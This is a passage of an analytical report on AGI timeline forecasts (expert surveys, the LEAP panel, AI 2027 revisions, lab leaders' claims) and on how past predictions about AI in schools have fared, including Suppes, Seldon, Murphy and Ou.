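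The table leaves out the possibility that Bauschard emphasises, that systems short of AGI could change schools structurally. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this, say because such systems make take-home assessment worthless, in the 50% of cases where AGI has not arrived by 2036. That adds 5 percentage points and brings the total chance to 14.5%, more than a third of which would come from cases where AGI had not arrived by then.

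## What surveys of experts say about when AGI will arrive

The worked example assumed a 50% chance of AGI by 2036, but forecasts vary widely. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert surveyed in spring 2026 expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The forecasts differ partly because people were forecasting different things and partly because they disagree about AI.

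### How a survey produces a date

A timeline is a forecast of when a defined AI capability will exist, ideally with a probability for each date. Researchers therefore have to define the capability before they survey experts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues used "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to think about whether this was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

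Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents how many years it would be until the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having been reached. They asked the other half how likely it was to be reached within 10, 20 and 40 years. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves year by year. The headline date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%.

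Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half the experts to give years and half to give probabilities. The first group's answers reached a 50% chance after 17 years, and the second group's after 34. Because the assignment was random, a difference in expertise doesn't explain the gap.

A median also doesn't show how much people disagree. If three people expect AGI in 2030, 2050 and 2100, the median is 2050, and it would still be 2050 if the first had said 2027 and the third "never". In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw answers that Grace and colleagues had collected. Among the respondents who gave years, the median answer for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 20 years, but about 15% said 7 years or less and a similar share said 50 or more.

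News reports often pick out the early end of the range of expert forecasts. In the headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, experts say that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". That wording could describe a 60% chance or a 5% chance. In 2023 a journalist could have written that AI might outdo people at everything as soon as 2027, because respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 10% chance of that happening by then. They gave a 50% chance of it happening by 2047.

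### The 2026 expert panel

The spring 2026 figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Its experts are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute also asks the same questions of members of the public and about 60 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

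In the panel's eighth wave, the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, and their median date was 2047.

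The assumption is easy to overlook. To get the overall chance of AGI by each date, one has to multiply by 80%, which gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The experts' answers therefore reach even odds only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it combines the medians of separate answers.)

Strictly, panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would accept that AGI exists, which could be years after a qualifying system first exists. The institute asks questions like this so that it can score the answers later, but they are easy to misread. In an earlier wave, it asked what share of the panel in 2030 would describe AI progress as "rapid", then reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone certain that progress will fall short of "rapid" could still expect 30% of panellists to call it that. They would correctly answer 30%, although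 their probability of rapid progress is zero. The blogger titotal explained the error in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its report and its forum post, *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question doesn't have this fault, because the institute did ask for a probability.

The institute has no earlier AGI date from the panel to compare with 2050. But it did ask twice, about nine months apart, how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that puts electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants changed their answers by a point or less.

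Panellists answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before that autumn's models came out, and one of their forecasts was nearly reached before the survey closed. The research organisation METR measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, counted in the hours a human expert would need. When the survey opened, the best system could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability, and the median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

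### Earlier surveys of AI researchers

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. In a smaller survey a year earlier, the date for the same question was 2060. Between 2016 and 2022, the date had moved by only one year.

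The survey asked some respondents instead when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 2116, 69 years after the date for tasks. This gap is odd, because a job is roughly a collection of tasks. If machines could do every task that a plumber, a judge and a teacher do, it is hard to see why they would need decades more to do the jobs. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found a gap of more than sixty years.

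Grace and colleagues do not know the reason. They mention that before the occupation question, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a particular difficult job may well make full automation seem further away than the phrase "every task" does. Whatever the explanation, many of these researchers cannot have had a settled view of when machines will match people, because the two questions produced such different dates.

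Adamczewski found evidence that the 2047 figure has been reported far more widely than the 2116 one. He recommends combining the two questions and giving a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. Even this range doesn't show how much researchers disagree, since the middle half of them put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

People often cite a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, as evidence for long timelines. Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that 76% of the survey's 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a method rather than a date, so a researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect someone to find the missing idea next year.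 Others do draw conclusions about timing, such as Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills and said in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years.

### Laboratory leaders and the *AI 2027* forecasters

People who run AI companies have generally given earlier dates than the surveys. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of rapid AI progress published that April, noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by about 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI's president said that AGI was already here.

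Nathan Benaich, an investor at Air Street Capital, also made a prediction, ending the forecasts in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, an essay on whether that forecast can be graded, Lee (2026) points out that it is the only one on Benaich's list without a definition. Benaich grades his predictions each year, and counted two of his previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, but he will have trouble grading this one without a definition.

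The AI Futures Project forecasters who wrote *AI 2027* state their milestones and probabilities precisely and revise them often. In April 2025 they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later because most of the probability fell in the years after 2027. They moved their dates later during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved them earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, went from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut his estimate of how long a task such a coder would have to manage from three years to one.

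That was a judgement call, and the group admits that its method requires such calls. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They acknowledge there that nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does.

The biggest revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that happening by November below 4%. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company with such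 a system would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the system. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, but thought them very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

These revisions have confused reporting on the group. On 12 October 2026 Voss presented as news that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast from 2027 to 2034, but Kokotajlo had made that change in January and had shortened his forecasts twice since.

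In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) says the November revision goes in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility.

Forecasters tend to revise their AGI timelines in the same direction at the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks well-known individuals and shows that only one of them moved to an earlier date during 2025, while everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 did so. Some of this is to be expected, because these people share much of their evidence. But if forecasters reliably move later in a year of disappointing models and earlier in a year of impressive ones, they are probably giving too much weight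 to the latest releases.

### Why the forecasts differ

| Forecast | Date of answers | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 50% by 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
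| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Definitions explain less of the variation than one might expect. Lifland and colleagues describe the system in the last row as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, a higher standard than the 90th percentile, yet they expect it decades sooner than the LEAP experts expect AGI. The LEAP question adds conditions about cost, commercial availability and the panel's agreement, which might account for a few years of the difference but not for twenty.

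LEAP's definition excludes physical work, while "every task" presumably includes physical tasks such as wiring a house, which Grace and colleagues also asked about individually. So the harder milestone got the earlier date, even though its forecasters answered two and a half years before the LEAP panel and had seen much weaker models. Differences in who was asked and how the questions were worded seem to have mattered more than what the milestone covered.

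The choice of respondents matters within surveys too. In all three rounds of the researcher survey, people whose first degree was from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than people whose first degree was from North America. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers, found a divide between those at leading AI companies and those in universities. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* warns that a pooled forecast can move just because different people answered it. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem in its question about AI's importance by comparing answers from the same 264 people.

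The leaders of AI companies have a financial interest in predicting that AGI will arrive soon, because investors will pay more for a company that is about to build it. This is a good reason not to take their word for it, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The AI Futures Project gives similar or earlier dates, and it uses them to argue that companies should pause, not to attract investors.

Much of the real disagreement is about what happens when AI speeds up AI research. Suppose three people agree at the end of 2026 that AGI needs another ten years of research at the historical pace.

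- The first expects the historical pace to continue, and so forecasts AGI for the end of 2036.
- The second thinks research is already going 1.7 times as fast and will stay at that speed. Ten years of progress would then take a little under six, which means late 2032.
- The third also starts from 1.7 but expects the speed to double every year. The first two years bring 5.1 years' worth of progress, and the remainder takes less than nine months, so AGI arrives in the second half of 2029.

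Their dates are seven years apart, although they agree about how much research remains.

Experts do not agree on which of these is most realistic. When Grace and colleagues presented the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly right. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, also found disagreement about what automating AI research would lead to. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the dynamics poorly understood, but says the feedback will be dampened because any step that requires making things, such as better chips, cannot go arbitrarily fast.

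### Whether anyone asked about teaching

Neither Grace and colleagues nor the Forecasting Research Institute, in its 2026 wave on AGI, asked when AI would be able to teach. Grace and colleagues asked about four occupations, none of which was teaching. Of their 39 tasks, the closest to school was writing a good high-school history essay, which is relevant to homework but involves no teaching. The institute asked whether AI would make Americans better or worse at solving problems over the next 20 years, but not whether schools would play a part. Among experts, 73% said better, compared with 49% of the public.

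Readers who want to know when AI could do a teacher's job have to infer it from the general milestones, which don't fit teaching very well. It is unclear whether primary teaching counts as "mainly non-physical", and even if it does, LEAP's definition leaves out the physical work of looking after children. Secondary teaching and university lecturing fit better, but a system could still meet the definition if it was poor at up to a tenth of their non-physical tasks, which could include motivating a bored class.

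### How well forecasters have done

The best reason to doubt the later dates is that most forecasters have recently underestimated AI. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, includes his own mistakes, such as forecasting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and got to 94% in September 2026.

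Forecasters were most wrong about original mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The LEAP experts were more optimistic a year later, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which its AI agents had found. A single early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast for 2040, but forecasters have missed on several measures, nearly always in the same direction, which looks like a bias.

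Company leaders have a more disputed record. The website AI Forecast Ledger tracks prominent predictions in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September 2026 it had marked only one of five settled predictions as correct, which was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included forecasts from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Todd considers company leaders only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. The two verdicts are compatible, because the Ledger marks a prediction that comes true nine months late as a miss. A nine-month delay may matter a lot to an investor, but a school system that takes seven years to change its exams would have done better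 to listen to the company leaders than to the superforecasters.

The *AI 2027* scenario has also run slightly late. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and they later raised this figure to about 75%.

None of this shows that AGI will come in 2027. Most of the forecasts Todd scored concern mathematics, programming and company revenue. Computers can often check proofs and code automatically, which makes it easier to train AI in mathematics and programming. Progress may be slower in work where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one, which includes much of teaching. Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or GDP by now. The forecasters who underestimated AI's progress were therefore accurate about its economic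 effects so far, which fits the case for a long adoption lag.

The surveys are therefore weak evidence for any particular year, but the experts' answers imply about a one in five chance that AGI will arrive by 2039, when a child who started school at 5 in 2026 will leave. A ministry that read "2050" and concluded that today's pupils would finish school before AGI arrived would be misreading the surveys. The experts gave their answers before the autumn of 2026, and given their record, one in five is more likely to be too low than too high.

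## Past predictions about AI in schools

People have been predicting what AI will do to schools since at least 1966, so some predictions are old enough to check. Checking one requires knowing what its author claimed, when it was supposed to happen, and whether it was about what machines could do or how schools would respond. Many authors gave no date, which makes it hard to show that they were wrong.

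### Tutors for every child

In 1966 the philosopher Patrick Suppes predicted in *The Uses of Computers in Education* that "in a few more years" millions of schoolchildren would have "a tutor as well-informed and responsive as Aristotle". He knew the technology well, having set up a laboratory at Stanford with IBM's help in 1963, where primary school children took maths courses on computers, according to Pacific Standard's *The Intellectual Father of Personalized Education*.

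Suppes described three kinds of system:

- Drill-and-practice systems set exercises on material a teacher had already covered. At a school near Stanford, each child spent five to ten minutes a day at a teletype machine. Children who got more than 80% right moved up a level the next day, and those who got less than 60% right moved down.
- Tutorial systems did most of the teaching of a topic themselves. They called a teacher when a pupil had gone through every available explanation and still fell short of the required standard.
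- Dialogue systems would let pupils ask their own questions.

The drills gave him some grounds for optimism. Over six days of practice on 48 types of arithmetic problem, one class improved from 53% correct to over 90% and halved the time it took. He reported no comparison group, though, and six days of practice on paper might have helped too.

Suppes's most famous prediction, a tutor as responsive as Aristotle, required a dialogue system, the kind of system he knew was furthest from working. In 1966 dialogue systems were only elementary prototypes. Suppes explained that the program would have to recognise exactly what a pupil was asking, which meant understanding the meaning of a sentence, and that for young children it would also have to recognise speech.

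Holmes, Bialik and Fadel say in *Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2019) that few schools or universities adopted even the simpler systems of the 1960s and 1970s, mainly because the software needed a university mainframe. Personal computers removed that obstacle in the 1980s, but almost all the programs written for them took every student through the same material in the same order.

A child with an internet connection can now ask a chatbot about nearly anything and get a relevant answer, which is much of what Suppes wanted from a dialogue system. ChatGPT came out 56 years after his article. He also wanted the tutor to use each pupil's record to choose the next problem, which general-purpose chatbots are not designed to do.

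### Online courses and the Stanford panel

Online courses raised similar hopes in the early 2010s. AI100's *Challenges and Opportunities (Annotated)*, by the experts behind a 2016 Stanford report on the future of AI, criticizes the "excessive hype and promises" about massive open online courses. It mentions San Jose State University's experiment with Udacity, a company that provided such courses. The university paused the project in July 2013, citing disappointing student outcomes. The university had been willing to try the courses, but they did not work well enough for its students, so slow adoption does not explain the failure.

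The Stanford report itself contains more careful predictions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) considered eight areas of city life, including education. They thought that by 2031, AI that interacted better with people would probably be assisting teachers in the classroom and at home. They also expected adaptive learning systems to become a core part of university teaching, because universities were under pressure to teach more students at lower cost. They did not expect formal education to disappear.

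By one measure, the prediction about teachers came true early. Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, cite a 2025 survey in which 53% of American English, maths and science teachers said they used AI in instructional tasks. But "assisted" is a low standard that a teacher could meet by occasionally asking a chatbot for a worksheet.

The panel was less successful at predicting how AI would reach teachers. Stone and colleagues expected students to explore past and fictional worlds in virtual reality. They thought AI was still rare in schools because schools lacked money and there was little data on whether it worked. Then free chatbots arrived, so the lack of money mattered much less. The lack of evidence did not stop schools either. Barnard and colleagues say schools are adopting AI tools faster than researchers can evaluate them.

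### Machines in place of teachers

Anthony Seldon, then vice-chancellor of the University of Buckingham, made a much bolder prediction at the British Science Festival in September 2017. Tes' *Machines will replace teachers within 10 years* reports that he said intelligent machines would take over the whole job of imparting knowledge, listening to pupils' voices, reading their faces and adapting to each child. Asked whether machines would also replace teachers as a source of inspiration, he said they would, and that he was "desperately sad" about it.

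Seldon expected this "in the next 10 years". The University of Buckingham's *Robots will replace teachers in the next ten years, Vice-Chancellor reveals* is dated 12 September 2017, so that period ends in September 2027. The headline goes further than his prediction, because he expected people to stay in the classroom to set up equipment, keep order and help children when necessary. The prediction could therefore come true even if every school still had staff in its classrooms.

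Teachers have a larger role in the book Anthony Seldon published the following year with Oladimeji Abidoye, a student at his university. According to the University of Buckingham's *The fourth education revolution by Anthony Seldon* (2018), each pupil would work with a virtual teacher, while the human teacher became a personal tutor who helped with problems, pastoral care and character. The best teachers would still give lessons to classes as small as ten. This fits better with Reiss's objection that one-to-one teaching is a poor model for younger pupils.

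Seldon also said that the big end-of-course exam was "drawing to a spluttering end", but exam boards in England are preparing new GCSEs and A-levels.

Seldon's main prediction has nine months left and looks almost certain to fail for ordinary schools. Most of the American schools in Campos and Singleton's survey did not even have a contract for an AI tutor. A few schools may already work roughly as he described, but his prediction was about teachers in general.

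### Reports that set general AI aside

At about the same time, more cautious authors were telling schools to concentrate on narrow AI. In January 2019, RAND Corporation researcher Robert Murphy published a report on AI and teaching. THE Journal's *AI in Education Shows Most Promise for the Repetitive and Predictable* explains that he divided AI into two categories. Narrow or weak AI performs a "single, specific function", and his examples included Siri and Alexa. Strong AI reasons much as people do, has common sense and solves new problems without preprogrammed knowledge of the task. He wrote that strong AI was still mostly an aspiration.

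Murphy discussed the narrow tools that schools were already using, namely tutoring systems, essay scorers and software that flags students at risk of dropping out. Herold (2019) reports in *Educators and Artificial Intelligence* that Murphy expected a "relatively modest impact" on classrooms, mostly in teaching procedural skills. Murphy did not think anyone could completely automate teaching, and he said in an interview that AI was very far from having the creativity, empathy and improvisation of a good teacher. He still held this view in May 2020, when Education Week (2020) described his argument that AI would keep a back-up role, such as giving feedback on drafts or helping to diagnose reading problems early.

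He had good reasons for expecting so little of these tools:

- Experts had to program a tutoring system with detailed knowledge of its subject, so tutoring systems worked best in well-defined subjects such as maths.
- Essay scorers mostly commented on matters like grammar rather than on the depth of a student's ideas.
- Schools' records lacked the detailed information about teaching and learning that developers would need to train better systems.

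Large language models largely avoid these obstacles. Developers train them on huge amounts of general text, so the models don't need school records or hand-written rules for each subject. They can also comment on an argument, although this doesn't mean that pupils learn from the comments. Murphy was right about the tools of 2019, but he treated the limits of software built for education as limits on any AI used in education.

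Fang Ou, an intern in the office of New Zealand's chief science adviser, gave a more explicit reason for setting AGI aside. In *On the impact and potential of AI in education*, Ou (2020) describes AGI as able to learn across different situations and react to the unexpected. Ou writes that AGI is "still several decades away" and focuses the report on narrow AI. Ou does not cite a source in that sentence or say who made the estimate. Ou finished the first version in December 2019 and updated it in May 2020.

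Ou's long timeline for AGI affects which technology Ou examines more than how much change Ou expects. Ou compares AI to electricity, expects very fast technological change and suggests reconsidering both the content and the purposes of education. Ou predicts that teachers will remain "pivotal", partly because good teaching involves a relationship as well as passing on knowledge.

Miao, Holmes and colleagues (2021) wrote *AI and education*, guidance for governments published by UNESCO, the United Nations agency responsible for education. They classify every application in their survey of current AI as narrow. They point out that an AI that forecasts the weather cannot predict the stock market. They call AGI "strong AI" and cite Searle for the term, although he used it in a different sense.

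They give no date for AGI but are doubtful about progress. They describe AI as "still in its infancy", repeat a 2019 suggestion by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis that progress would soon plateau, and say they are still waiting for the next big breakthrough. They also say that nobody can have a real conversation with a phone assistant, which was a fair description at the time.

Miao and colleagues already knew about GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. They describe it in a table of AI technologies as a system that can produce "impressive human-like text" but doesn't understand what it writes. They list it under "artificial creativity", alongside software that generates pictures of people who do not exist. They discuss educational chatbots in another chapter, for uses such as answering questions about admissions and deadlines. GPT-3's lack of understanding may have made it seem less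 important to schools than it was, even though a pupil can hand in a machine-written essay whether or not the machine understood the subject.

### Whether Fadel changed his mind

Charles Fadel, who co-wrote the 2019 book with two others, later wrote the OECD post that calls some form of AGI highly likely in the next decade. The book does not support reading the post as a cautious author's change of mind.

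Holmes and colleagues call the possibilities for AI in education profound but "overhyped" for now. They give no date of their own for AGI when they introduce the subject. The closest they come is a footnote quoting the journalist Dan Robitzski, who writes that "we're not even close" to an AI that is human-like and perhaps conscious. Someone could agree with him and still expect a less demanding form of AGI within ten or fifteen years.

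The book also includes a fairly ambitious IBM forecast that AI would converse fluently by around 2030 and would assist and coach people in the 2030s. Holmes and colleagues present it without disagreeing. So even in 2019, Fadel was willing to publish a timeline in which AI would coach people while many of that year's pupils were still in their twenties.

Fadel's post is undated, but it discusses systems built on large language models and companies' business definitions of AGI, so it probably dates from between 2023 and 2026. That would mean his decade ends between 2033 and 2036. His practical advice has hardly changed, though AGI has given him another reason for it. In 2019 he and his co-authors recommended a broad and versatile education as a hedge against an uncertain future, and in the post he recommends adaptability. He has been calling for a new curriculum for more than two decades, according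 to ProFuturo's *Charles Fadel*.

### How the predictions stand

| Prediction | Made | Due | About | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppes: millions of children have a tutor like Aristotle | 1966 | "A few more years" | Technology and access to it | Missed by about half a century; chatbots now provide much of the dialogue |
| Stone and colleagues: AI assists teachers | September 2016 | 2031 | Technology and schools | Already true of about half of American teachers in three main subjects |
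| Stone and colleagues: adaptive systems are a core part of university teaching | September 2016 | No exact date | Universities | Open |
| Seldon: machines do the instructing and teachers become assistants | September 2017 | September 2027 | Technology and schools | Almost certain to fail for schools in general |
| Seldon: big exams die out | May 2018 | No date | Schools and exam boards | No sign of it in England, where exam boards are preparing new courses |
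| Murphy: AI has a modest impact and does not replace teachers | January 2019 | No date | Schools | Right so far about teachers; too narrow about what AI would be used for |
| IBM, in Holmes and colleagues: AI converses fluently | Printed 2019 | Around 2030 | Technology | Came true years early |
| Ou: AGI is several decades away | December 2019 | 2040s or later | Technology | Open; some people say AGI is already here |
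| Marcus and Davis, in Miao and colleagues: AI progress plateaus | 2019 | "Soon" | Technology | Wrong |
| Fadel: some form of AGI is highly likely | Probably 2023–26 | About 2033–36 | Technology | Open |

### Too fast about schools, too slow about technology

Seldon is the clearest case of someone who expected schools to change faster than they have. His predictions about the technology were more accurate. Miao and colleagues reported in 2021 that some tutoring systems already tracked pupils' gaze to estimate their attention, and chatbots can now hold spoken conversations. But he went almost directly from what machines would be able to do to what schools would do, and allowed ten years for both, when England's current curriculum reform alone will take most of a decade.

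Suppes made a different mistake. Schools could not have adopted the Aristotle-like computer tutor he predicted, because nobody could build it in 1970. So the early failures of computer tutoring are weak evidence that schools resist good technology. Seldon's prediction is better evidence of that, although it is still unclear how well machines can do the job he predicted they would do.

The cautious authors were mostly right about teachers but wrong about which technology would matter. Ou may also turn out to be right about AGI. Answers from experts surveyed in spring 2026 imply a 50% chance of AGI only by the late 2050s, about four decades after Ou was writing. The mistake was to infer that if AGI was decades away, schools would be dealing with narrow tools until then. ChatGPT came out less than three years after Ou finished the first version. By the standards of Morris and colleagues, it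 was general but not yet competent at most tasks, so it did not clearly fit as either narrow AI or human-level AGI.

Ou and Murphy defined narrow AI as doing one thing and general AI as having common sense and handling surprises. A chatbot that can attempt an essay on any set text but sometimes invents quotations fits neither definition, which made such a system easy to miss. They might have worried sooner if they had asked when a machine would be able to produce a passable answer to most homework, because that question doesn't depend on AGI.

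They also assumed that schools would choose their AI. Murphy advised schools to be wary of developers who would not explain how their systems made decisions. Ou recommended pilot tests, and Miao and colleagues wanted governments to weigh benefits and risks before adopting anything at scale. This is good advice for anyone buying AI, but schools did not choose generative AI, which "came in through Wi-Fi", as the OECD's education director, Andreas Schleicher, puts it in *Using AI for education, not against it* (2026).

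Acting on these two mistaken predictions would have caused different problems for schools. A headteacher who believed Seldon in 2017 might have stopped recruiting maths teachers and would now be short of them. One who relied on Ou's timeline could have kept essays written at home as the main evidence of what pupils knew, and would have had to change that quickly in 2023. Stopping recruitment would have done more damage, but few heads were likely to do it, whereas keeping homework essays required no decision.

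### Which predictions people remember

These predictions are not a fair sample of what people expected. Pacific Standard's account of Suppes's article starts with his Aristotle prediction, as do most people who want to show how long educational computing has disappointed. Hardly anyone quotes a much better forecast from the same article, that a high percentage of university graduates would soon have had some systematic training in using computers.

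Selective reporting can make past predictions about AI in schools look much less accurate than they were. Suppose 100 people make predictions about schools, and five of them wrongly say that machines will replace teachers within ten years. If newspapers report only those five, someone who checks the articles ten years later will find only wrong predictions, even if the other 95 people were right.

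Selection bias affects the cautious authors too. A search for 2019 reports that dismissed AGI as distant will mostly find people who failed to anticipate general-purpose chatbots, because those who did anticipate them had less reason to write only about narrow AI. The sample is also small, and the book, the UNESCO guidance and the later forecast are not three independent judgements. Wayne Holmes helped to write both the 2019 book and the guidance, and Fadel contributed to both the book and the forecast.

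Surveys that published ordinary answers along with striking ones help reduce the problem. In 2018 Pew Research Center asked experts what AI would do by 2030. A professor in Israel expected education to adapt to each pupil's needs and abilities. Christine Boese, who worked in digital strategy, thought people had vastly overstated AI's promise and expected it to work only in some areas. An anonymous respondent said that organisations and professions usually take much longer than 12 years to adapt to changing technology.

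Barry Hughes, of the University of Denver, expected AI use to grow rapidly in informal education and more ambivalently in formal education. So far he looks about right. More than half of American secondary pupils now say they use AI for school, while schools are still deciding how to respond. But Pew collected many answers, and some were bound to look accurate by 2026. Hughes's success is a reason to take the difference between pupils and schools seriously, but only weak evidence that he would be right again.

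## Tests of what current systems can do

Ou's forecast that AGI was several decades away would already be wrong if two claims from September 2026 were right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Neither offered a test, but other people have tested Astra and its successors in detail. Their results are much more informative about puzzles, mathematics and office work than about teaching.

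### The claims and the replies

Brockman said that anyone looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to about now, and perhaps to Astra. Bauschard compares this with the first smartphone, which began the smartphone era without having every feature of today's phones. No test on launch day could settle a claim about how people will later see this period. But AGI Society also quotes Brockman as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there", and tests can bear on that. He was particularly impressed that Astra could operate a computer, for example by filling in forms and working through spreadsheets.

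Huang was blunter, but he had a financial interest in the claim because Nvidia sells AI chips. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* adds that he had already announced AGI in March, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. If he thought AGI existed in March, Astra's release in September can't have persuaded him.

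OpenAI itself was more careful. Its official account announced Astra with benchmark scores and did not use the term AGI. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast.

Two Australian researchers gave Information Age different objections. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but a few such failures would not count against AGI as Morris and colleagues define it, because they require a system to match people on most cognitive tasks, not all. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, said that nobody has a definition stable enough to judge Astra against. If she is right, Walsh has no firmer basis for denying that Astra is AGI than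 Huang has for saying it is.

Whether current systems count as AGI depends heavily on the definition. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, describes a first stage, "competent AGI", that works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision and notices gaps in its knowledge but does not reliably fill them. Most people would call a system confined to one domain narrow AI.

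Gary Marcus wrongly suggested in 2019 that progress would soon plateau, but his reply is the most useful because it can be checked against later results. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepted that the model seemed to be a genuine advance and thought the key question was how robust its new abilities were. He expected it to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

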